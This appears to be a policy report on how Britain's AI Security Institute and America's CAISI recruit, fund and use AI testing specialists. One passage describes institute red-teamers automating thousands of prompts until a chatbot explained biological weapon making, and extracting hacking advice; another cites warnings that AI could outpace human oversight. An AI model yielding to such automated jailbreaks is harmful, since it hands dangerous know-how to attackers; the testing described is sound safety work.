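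The administration also pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees across the government in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). Few of them can have been frontier AI researchers, but the cuts directly caused some of the skills gaps that auditors later found. The cuts also gave anyone considering a federal job good reason to doubt that it would last. Someone might accept a 37% pay cut for a secure and interesting job, but be much less willing to do so for one that could disappear in six months.

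### How small is the pool?

Governments are competing for a small group of AI specialists. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) divides the expertise needed in an AI emergency into eight categories, from testing models to investigating tampered data, and concludes that most of the critical experts work outside government. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a think tank, finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies.

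Private employers are short of specialists too. In the Cambridge survey, 41% of financial institutions named a lack of talent as an obstacle, compared with 47% of regulators. They differed much more on training, with almost half of the regulators naming a lack of it among their main obstacles, compared with 17% of firms. A government can fix a lack of training without offering higher pay than private employers.

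The pool looks less inadequate when compared with the number of people a testing institute needs. A government that wanted 100 machine-learning researchers and hired nine new doctorate holders a year would need more than 11 years to reach that number, even if nobody left. If it attracted one in ten of the 459, or about 46 a year, it would need a little over two years.

New graduates, however, need experienced colleagues, who are scarcer. Glass.ai's search found 373 full-time safety staff at four frontier developers. Three governments that each wanted 50 people with that background would need the equivalent of 40% of them, so they can't all staff their institutes from those four companies alone. Recruiting from capabilities teams, universities and non-profits as well makes the task more realistic.

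### What goes wrong without specialists

Most immediately, the shortage leads officials to rely on what companies tell them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) studied 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Defense Department. Some officials struggled to find technical experts, such as data scientists, to judge contractors' proposals. In some cases a company introduced a product before the agency had set any requirement for AI, which gives the seller a large say in defining the problem and in deciding whether the product solves it. Officials also lacked experts who could assess how well AI systems performed, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (2026).

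These officials were buying AI, but regulators have the same difficulty judging it. Regulators also usually have less bargaining power, because they can't refuse to pay for a product as a customer can.

Only 24% of financial authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

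Guidance can also arrive late. GAO reported in December 2023 that the White House budget office had not yet given agencies the guidance on acquiring and using AI that the 2020 law required. The office had supplied most of it by May 2024. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised financial regulators for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to HFW's *AI in financial services* (2026). Neither case proves that a lack of experts was to blame. Officials may wait because they don't understand a technology, because other work seems more urgent, or because ministers have told them not to burden business. Bird & Bird's survey *AI regulation in the UK* does connect inaction with a lack of expertise, noting that some British regulators have too little money and expertise to deal with AI in a meaningful way.

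A shortage of people who can interpret tests is less visible than a shortage of people who can run them. A minister who read AISI's first results on Mythos might have decided that companies had a year to improve their defences. Even if the tests were excellent, that decision could have been wrong, because the final model was stronger than the version tested. The minister would have needed an adviser to ask which version AISI had tested and what would happen if the next one were better.

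### Could governments buy the advice instead?

Some people think governments need good generalists more than they need researchers. The Computer Weekly opinion article *The digital education problem at the heart of government transformation* distinguishes "tech skills" from "business expertise" and argues that counting technical vacancies misses much of what government lacks. An older NAO report, described in Paul's *NAO Highlights Risk of Lack of Government Digital Skills Experience*, found a "consistent pattern of underperformance" in 25 years of digital projects and urged better digital skills for decision-makers.

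The argument is fairly strong when applied to AI. Most of a regulator's work is interpreting laws, consulting people and weighing costs, which a machine-learning researcher may do badly. Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly. An official who left a developer in 2023 and stopped doing research would know mainly about models that few people still use. A government could hire a company such as Apollo Research whenever it needed a test, instead of building an expensive team that would have little to do between model releases.

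A government that buys outside advice still needs someone who can judge the bids. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and gets two bids (the numbers are invented). One firm offers to run 2,000 multiple-choice questions for $200,000. Another offers 30 long laboratory simulations, marked by biologists, for $900,000. If the model already does well on every written test, the regulator would learn almost nothing from another 2,000 questions. A capable generalist could easily choose the first bid anyway, because it costs much less and offers a large sample and a precise score.

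The audits suggest that this happens with far simpler technology. The officials in GAO's audit had trouble judging proposals because they lacked technical colleagues. In Britain, the NAO found that the government had not aligned the responsibilities, skills and resources needed to lead digital procurement, according to Government Transformation's *NAO highlights critical gaps in Government digital procurement* (2025). A government that buys advice therefore needs fewer specialists, but it still needs some.

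Outside testers may also depend on the developers for access or other contracts, and a government that has to negotiate a contract before each release might not arrange testing in time. A government should therefore be able to run at least the most important tests itself. People who disagree about much else in AI policy agree on this. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) defends a technical agency as a way to make AI trustworthy. The America First Policy Institute complains that CAISI lacks proper funding and a basis in law, and the Hyperdimensional essay argues that the federal government should be able to evaluate catastrophic risks from malicious users.

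*Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study based on interviews with British regulators, found that they struggled to attract and keep AI specialists, and proposed a common pool of expertise that all of them could use. For most purposes, that seems more sensible than giving every regulator its own laboratory. A transport regulator might need a machine-learning researcher for only three weeks a year, so it could borrow one instead of creating a job. It would still need a member of staff who knew when to ask for help and could explain to the researcher how the railway's signalling system worked.

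## How did Britain build a research institute inside the civil service?

Britain set up a small team in 2023 with £100 million, paid its technical staff an allowance on top of civil-service salaries, and let it hire them from almost any country. That team is now AISI, which had more than 100 technical staff by June 2026. It still pays far less than AI companies, and in 2026 it lost its chief scientist and part of its alignment team.

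### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. He later recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His government created the Frontier AI Taskforce that year, and in November he launched its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

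The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for doing this work inside the state. It argued that only governments can run tests that depend on very sensitive national security knowledge, and that governments need to understand AI better before they can make good policy about it. Outside advisers could supply some of that understanding, so the security argument is the better reason for employing testers directly. It isn't conclusive, though, because governments also give some contractors security clearance.

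Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded and now chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. A stake worth $1 million at the lower valuation could have grown to as much as $225 million, though later share issues would have reduced that. Hogarth called his choice "expensive" but right, but a government can't count on finding many people who would do the same.

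In an early progress report, the AI Security Institute described itself as a "startup inside the government". The report did not describe the bureaucracy the institute had overcome, though other governments would have found the details useful.

The government renamed the institute in February 2025 and narrowed its scope. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the industry, objected to the renamed institute's closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that frontier models carry security risks of their own when armed forces and intelligence agencies use them.

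### How the institute hires

According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page in November 2026, a machine-learning researcher who wants to join sends a CV and a short written statement, then takes one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. Two to four interviews follow, including one with the institute's leaders. The institute can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality.

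Applicants for policy and operations jobs must meet the civil service's usual nationality rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain in Britain. However, the institute does not require them to use the STAR format, in which candidates describe a situation, their task, the action they took and its result. Civil servants learn to answer that way, so the format probably favours people who already work in government.

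Security vetting could still limit what the researcher from San Francisco worked on at first. Two of the institute's vetting levels normally require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest normally requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but a newcomer might wait years before doing the most secret work.

Her pay would combine an ordinary civil-service base salary with a "technical talent allowance", which is extra money she could spend as she liked. The allowance presumably lets the institute pay a scarce specialist more without raising pay for everyone else in her grade.

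The split also affects her pension, because the institute contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance. If she earned £145,000, with an invented split of £70,000 base and £75,000 allowance, the institute would add about £20,300 to her pension. If the whole £145,000 were base salary, it would add about £42,000. Candidates therefore need to compare pensions as well as salaries.

Staff below the senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times. Some British recruits turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The American General Schedule has almost the same ceiling, $197,200, so a higher ceiling can't explain why Britain has had more success than America in hiring AI specialists, although a given salary may compete better with London's technology firms than with San Francisco's.

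The job's other attractions probably matter more. The institute offers early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines, and opportunities to publish. Many new PhD graduates seem to choose universities for similar freedoms, but few universities can offer access to an unreleased model. Some staff also want to influence policy. Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved to government partly because he thought coordination was important and under-resourced.

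Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. An American agency that hired only citizens could not have recruited a Briton for the same job.

The institute also takes people on secondment (a temporary loan from another employer) and on consulting contracts. Many permanent staff also treat the job as temporary. Some described it to The New York Times as a "tour of duty" before returning to industry or academia.

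### What the money adds up to

The published budget figures range from £66 million to £360 million, mainly because some cover one year and others cover several. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page gave its funding as £66 million per financial year. Mint reported the same annual figure, and also that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025. That sum would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year, so it was almost certainly meant to cover several years.

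The £360 million reported in May 2026 is probably a running total. The original £100 million and the £240 million from 2025 add up to £340 million, which leaves £20 million unexplained.

On 24 October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, along with £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article does not specify how many years the £120 million covers. It would raise the institute's annual budget from £66 million to £106 million if spread over three years, or to £186 million if spent in one.

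| Amount | Date | What it probably represents |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 2023 | Initial funding for the taskforce |
| £240 million | 2025 | Several years' funding for the institute |
| £66 million | June 2026 | One financial year's funding |
| £360 million | May 2026 | Total funding since 2023, including money not yet spent |
| £120 million | October 2026 | Extra funding over an unstated period |

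A larger figure appeared in November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the Budget put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review, the government's plan for several years of departmental budgets. Only part of the £500 million can be for the institute. The £200 million is also less than the £240 million reported for the institute alone in 2025, so the two sums must have been calculated on different bases.

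The institute also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. That figure is the value of machines it shares with other researchers, so it is not part of the institute's budget.

Sources also disagree about the number of staff. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026. In June the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, and listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The institute is more likely to know its own headcount, so the total was probably well above 100.

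If the institute paid 100 technical staff the full £145,000 each, salaries would cost £14.5 million. Pension contributions would add at most £4.2 million, bringing the total to less than a third of the £66 million. This excludes senior leaders, other staff and payroll taxes, but the institute could probably still afford to pay its researchers a good deal more if the government raised the pay ceiling. America's testing centre, by contrast, has little room to raise salaries because its budget is small.

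### Who left in 2026

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, left to found a non-profit with colleagues from its alignment team and people from Timaeus, a small research organisation. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch in mid-June, when the non-profit was called Sequent; it is now called Resolution. Most of its office-based staff will work in Berkeley, California, with others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

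Its founders doubt that experiments at AI companies will provide confidence in a superintelligent system's safety before anyone trains it. They want to combine mathematical theory with experiments and have AI agents do much of the work. One aim is to prove that, under certain assumptions, a training method would make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough data and training time. They do not expect to prove this for real neural networks but hope to bring practice closer to the assumptions.

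In their launch post, the founders say they did not join an AI company because they might need to warn the public loudly if they find only obstacles, and because they believe company researchers have converged on too few approaches. They also explain why small non-profits would struggle to pay for enough security and computing. They don't explain why they couldn't do the work at AISI, so their departure isn't clear evidence that government pay or bureaucracy drove them out.

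Money did make the alternative attractive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls its $160 million for Resolution its largest AI safety grant ever. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July. At that summer's exchange rate, the grant was worth about £120 million, nearly two years of AISI's budget.

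Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. AISI's own alignment grant scheme, which Irving's team had run, took seven months to choose its first winners. Resolution promises pay well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though it won't match the equity that frontier developers offer.

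Britain can still benefit from these researchers' work, because Resolution plans to publish its results by default after checking whether they could be misused. But Irving no longer works inside government, where ministers could ask him about a test result. His new organisation will also compete with the institute for staff. Its founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may make the shortage worse.

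Other senior people had moved too. The institute lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. Antony Declercq, its former head of institutional strategy, had led the government's work on designing institutions for AI security regulation and is now at the research organisation RAND Europe, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. Britain would want that knowledge if it ever turned the institute into a regulator.

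Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time jobs but stayed involved with the government. Leung, who had previously led OpenAI's governance team, also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). The Cabinet Office said on 23 September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), that she would leave both posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

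Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June. Henry de Zoete was director by 7 September, and by late November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. Replacing an interim director is normal, but within the same six months the institute's chief scientist had also left and its chief technology officer had stepped back.

None of this gives a turnover rate for the other staff, which would be much better evidence about retention. Tours of duty make some turnover inevitable, so a government that relies on them has to keep recruiting. To maintain a staff of 100 specialists, the institute would have to hire 50 a year if each stayed two years, or 25 a year if each stayed four.

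On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings, including an engineering lead, a senior software engineer for chemical and biological risks, and a workstream lead in the alignment team. At least four others, including one for a research director, were invitations to express interest rather than ordinary vacancies. On 23 November the careers page listed no open technical roles, without explanation, although it still advertised a workplace technology job. The institute might have filled the posts, withdrawn them or paused between rounds, so the lack of technical listings isn't evidence of a hiring freeze or of trouble recruiting.

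### What the expertise produced

The institute's staff can find faults that developers have missed. They have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they tested, according to The New York Times. Its reporter watched four staff members get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first, so they used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it complied. Davies's team also got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in only about six hours. The institute shares such results with the developers, who try to fix the problem and report back.

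When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside America with access to it for safety testing. AISI published findings six days after the announcement, though it had first worked with a weaker version. It also found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours.

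The AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023, and its long series of tests may be more useful to ministers than any single result. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* published the first two years of results together. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes one trend in the tests. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

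If the length of the tasks doubles every eight months, they will be about 2.8 times as long after a year. If it doubles every five months, they will be about 5.3 times as long. A minister planning a two-year cyber defence programme would need to know which rate applied, and no one could work that out by testing only the latest model.

Other governments have copied the approach. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. The institute also gives away some of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, so researchers elsewhere don't have to build their own.

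### Testing by invitation

The institute has no regulatory power, so it can't force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

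Sources also disagree about what testers can learn about how developers make their models. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be partly true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details. Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on will find it harder to tell whether it answers well because of real ability or because it has seen the questions before.

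In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than a year later, it had not introduced a bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the delay and proposed a law against developing superintelligence, with the institute as the regulator. When asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding powers, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

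Her answer makes sense for a bank's chatbot, but it doesn't help much with a model that nobody has released yet. Making the institute a regulator would have drawbacks too. Developers might share less with researchers who could use the information against them, and staff who joined to do research might not want to prepare legal cases. A narrower law could require developers to give the institute access before release, and leave any decision to block a model to another body. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, made a similar suggestion when he told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

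Another problem is that outside scientists can't check all of the tests behind the AI Security Institute's advice. The institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. This secrecy is reasonable for instructions that would help someone make a weapon.

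Parliament could make up for some of this by questioning the institute's leaders in private. In September 2026, however, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had not confirmed a meeting his committee requested in July for almost two months. It then proposed a date when Members of Parliament would be away at their party conferences. The committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The delay may have been poor administration at a busy time, but an institute with so much unpublished work should answer Parliament faster.

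### The directors' letter

de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, warned about AI systems that build better AI systems without human involvement. Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, and it did so the next day. They told him that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. They believed, though they remained highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

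The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The passages that Burnham and the press quoted contain warnings but no request for money, staff or legal powers.

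Burnham's response gave the institute more work. It is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries that want help making frontier models safe. He also asked AI companies to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring it. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the institute's annual budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart. That ratio fits the older figure of £66 million better than any figure that includes October's money. Unless some of the extra £120 million goes on hiring, the same specialists will have to write the standards, advise other countries and test each new model before its release.

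## Why has the American testing centre stayed small?

CAISI has stayed small mainly because Congress gives it only $10 million a year and has never passed a law setting out its job. In 2026 it also lost capacity for reasons that had little to do with its budget. The White House removed one director after four days, the next resigned after three months, and the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

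Hardly anyone defends CAISI's $10 million in funding. The Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, the committee's senior Democrat, President Trump's science adviser and OpenAI have all said the centre should have more.

### Ten million dollars a year

The Biden administration put the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025, the money stayed the same. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.)

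CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI was getting the loan over two years, which brought its funding for the year to about $15 million. Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's money if the loan is counted and more than eight times if it isn't, which probably explains why press comparisons of the two differ. A two-year loan can pay for computing time, but it is a poor basis for hiring researchers, whose salaries continue after the loan runs out.

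In the agreement behind the fiscal 2026 spending law, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still comply.

For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to expand AI work at NIST while shrinking the agency's overall budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes raising spending on all its AI work from $56 million to $73 million, and the number of AI positions from 93 to 127. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, though two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added. If CAISI got the entire $17 million increase, it would have $27 million. If it kept only its present share of NIST's AI money,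 it would have about $13 million.

### What a few dozen people can test

AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer, so CAISI had fewer than 50 people if AISI had 150, and at most 33 if AISI had 100. NIST's budget provides a rough check. NIST's AI work costs about $600,000 per position, including equipment and contracts, so $15 million would support about 25 positions. A reasonable guess is that CAISI has about 30 people.

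Paying thirty people the General Schedule's maximum salary of $197,200 would cost $5.9 million. That would leave CAISI about $9 million of its $15 million for benefits, computing and everything else, but only about $4 million once the loan ended.

Suppose testing one frontier model for deception, hacking ability and help with biological weapons takes 12 people three weeks (an invented figure). A staff of 30 could test two models at once, which would leave six people for CAISI's other work. That work includes managing voluntary agreements with developers, assessing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. Developers also tend to release models close together, so CAISI would often have to choose which ones to test properly.

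CAISI's staff seem to be highly skilled. Transformer reports that many people consider them some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models describe several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about CAISI's ability, since some of its findings may be secret and it may have concentrated on other questions. It does suggest that developers preparing a release currently learn more from the British testers.

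Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee on 22 July 2026 that governments struggle to recruit people who can test models, because these people could easily earn more in the private sector. He said CAISI should be able to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and added that this "does require resources". Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had asked him about CAISI's budget, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year.

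### How $100 million became $20 million

Congress first tried to give the centre a legal basis in 2024. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's supporters. The committee passed the bill that September, but it never became law.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. It would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats thought went too far, so CAISI's funding was tied to one of the most contentious questions in AI policy. Separating the funding from that question gave legislation for the centre a better chance of passing, but with much less money.

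The separate bill on CAISI is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June and the House Science Committee advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's vote was unanimous, but the bill authorises only $20 million a year.

Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House procedural rule that prevents a bill from allocating more to an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which controls spending bills. CAISI's ceiling was $20 million. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped attempts to raise the amount before anyone could formally introduce them. According to Roll Call, however, Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million at the committee's meeting, called the lower figure "insufficient", and then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know exactly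 how much CAISI needed. Both accounts may be right, since a sponsor who expects to lose on procedure has a good reason to withdraw.

Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

| Measure | Money for CAISI | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 spending law | Up to $10 million | In force for that year |
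| Draft Great American AI Act | Authorises $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| H.R. 9363 | Authorises $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Passed committee on 25 June 2026 |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | Would have authorised $100 million a year | Obernolte withdrew it |

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would also limit the number of well-paid specialists. The commerce secretary could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules, at salaries no higher than the vice president's. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew that too. The limit would suit a centre of 30 people fairly well, since half of them could be hired on these terms, but at a centre with $100 million and 200 people, only 7.5% could.

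The bill's dates are also slightly inconsistent. It authorises $120 million over six fiscal years but would expire five years after taking effect. If the president signed it in December 2026, CAISI would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year covered by the authorisation.

### Why an authorisation would not be enough

PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* notes that the money under H.R. 9363 would still need an appropriation every year. A separate bill on competition with China would authorise $100 million, which would also need an annual appropriation.

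In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved a fiscal 2027 bill for commerce, justice and science that would cut NIST's research funding. The bill provides $725 million for research, excluding local projects, which is $119 million less than the year before, according to the committee's Democrats. But a month later, the Science Committee voted to expand CAISI.

Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million would take $90 million, about 12% of that smaller research account. The appropriators would have to cut NIST's work in areas such as quantum computing, cybersecurity and fire safety even further, or take the money from another agency in the same bill. CAISI's budget would then be larger than what NIST now spends on all its AI work. Members of the Science Committee could support $100 million without choosing what to cut, so their agreement is less significant than it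 seems.

Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 spending bills by mid-November, more than a month after the fiscal year began. It usually covers such gaps with temporary laws that continue the previous year's funding, which would keep CAISI at $10 million for longer.

### The December session

On 24 November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI framework, with $100 million a year for CAISI, before the new Congress opened on 3 January 2027. The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported his plan in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Neither the framework nor H.R. 9363 had become law by the start of December, so Congress had not yet changed CAISI's budget or legal position that session.

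The annual defence bill was one possible route for H.R. 9363, which would amend a 2020 AI law that was also passed as part of a defence bill. But the 2026 defence bill was in trouble. The House had passed its version, but the Senate had failed to begin debate in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lau and colleagues reported that the AI provisions lawmakers were trying to add in November mostly concerned chip exports to China. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had made those provisions more urgent.

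If the bills lapse in January, the Democrats who will then control both chambers may well be more generous to CAISI, judging by Lofgren's comments. They will still need President Trump to sign any new bill and appropriators to fund it.

### Two directors in one spring

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and left the post four days later. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the administration asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

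A government has good reasons to worry when someone who recently worked for a developer takes charge of testing that developer's models. Britain faced a similar problem with Ian Hogarth, who sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute that became AISI. The Commerce Department could have asked Burns to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about Anthropic. If it considered his past disqualifying, it could have rejected him before he started.

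His removal makes Kratsios's plan for tours of duty harder to carry out. Such tours depend on people moving from developers to government and back, and Burns had just made the move into government. The Glass.ai search described earlier found 373 safety staff at four frontier developers, 119 of them at Anthropic. If other candidates conclude that having worked at Anthropic rules them out, CAISI loses almost a third of that group. Staff at the other three companies may wonder whether their employer will be the next to fall out of favour.

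Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over CAISI about a week after the Post's report and resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became CAISI's acting director, and he still had both jobs in November. NIST has about 2,700 positions, so Raman can't give CAISI the attention of a full-time director. Someone considering a job at CAISI also wouldn't know who would be in charge a few months later, or what that person would want the centre to do.

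### The assessments nobody can read

In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News.

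The halt probably harms recruitment, because the freedom to publish is one of the few things a government can offer researchers instead of a higher salary. It also makes the centre's case for funding harder to judge. Appropriators can't read its recent assessments to see what CAISI did with $10 million, and outside scientists can't check them for mistakes.

Some secrecy is necessary, for instance about exactly how a tester got a model to help with a weapon. CAISI could withhold those details and still publish which models it tested, for how long and with what general result. H.R. 9363 would let the director publish assessments "as the Director determines appropriate" but would not require publication. Information from a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to its release.

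### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

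Critics worry that the White House could change or bury CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. According to an Associated Press story in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter needing secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The halt to published assessments makes this worry more plausible, because if the White House ignored a CAISI warning about a model, the public might never find out.

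On a more hopeful reading, officials who work near the president's advisers have a better chance of influencing them. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Supporters of the move also think it could bring the centre more money, which Kratsios has already told Congress it needs.

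One detail in Reuters's account counts against the hopeful reading. According to a senior Commerce Department official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around April. If they accepted, two White House officials were already helping to manage CAISI when it lost the right to publish and when, in June, the administration made its biggest decision on frontier models with little regard for CAISI's tests. Having the officials in the same building may help more, but that is far from certain.

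The move also creates a practical problem. If CAISI has about 30 people, losing three senior ones means losing a tenth of its staff and much of its management.

H.R. 9363 proposes another way to get the same influence. The president's staff would have to include CAISI's director whenever they brought agencies together to discuss AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would stay at NIST, with a separate staff and budget, and would find it easier to deliver unwelcome news than an official whose boss is at the meeting.

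CAISI's place in the administration's newer plans is also unclear. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The force has since met the companies that signed September's voluntary safety accord. The companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role is left for government testing if the companies are setting up or hiring their own evaluators.

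### Money, legal authority or political standing?

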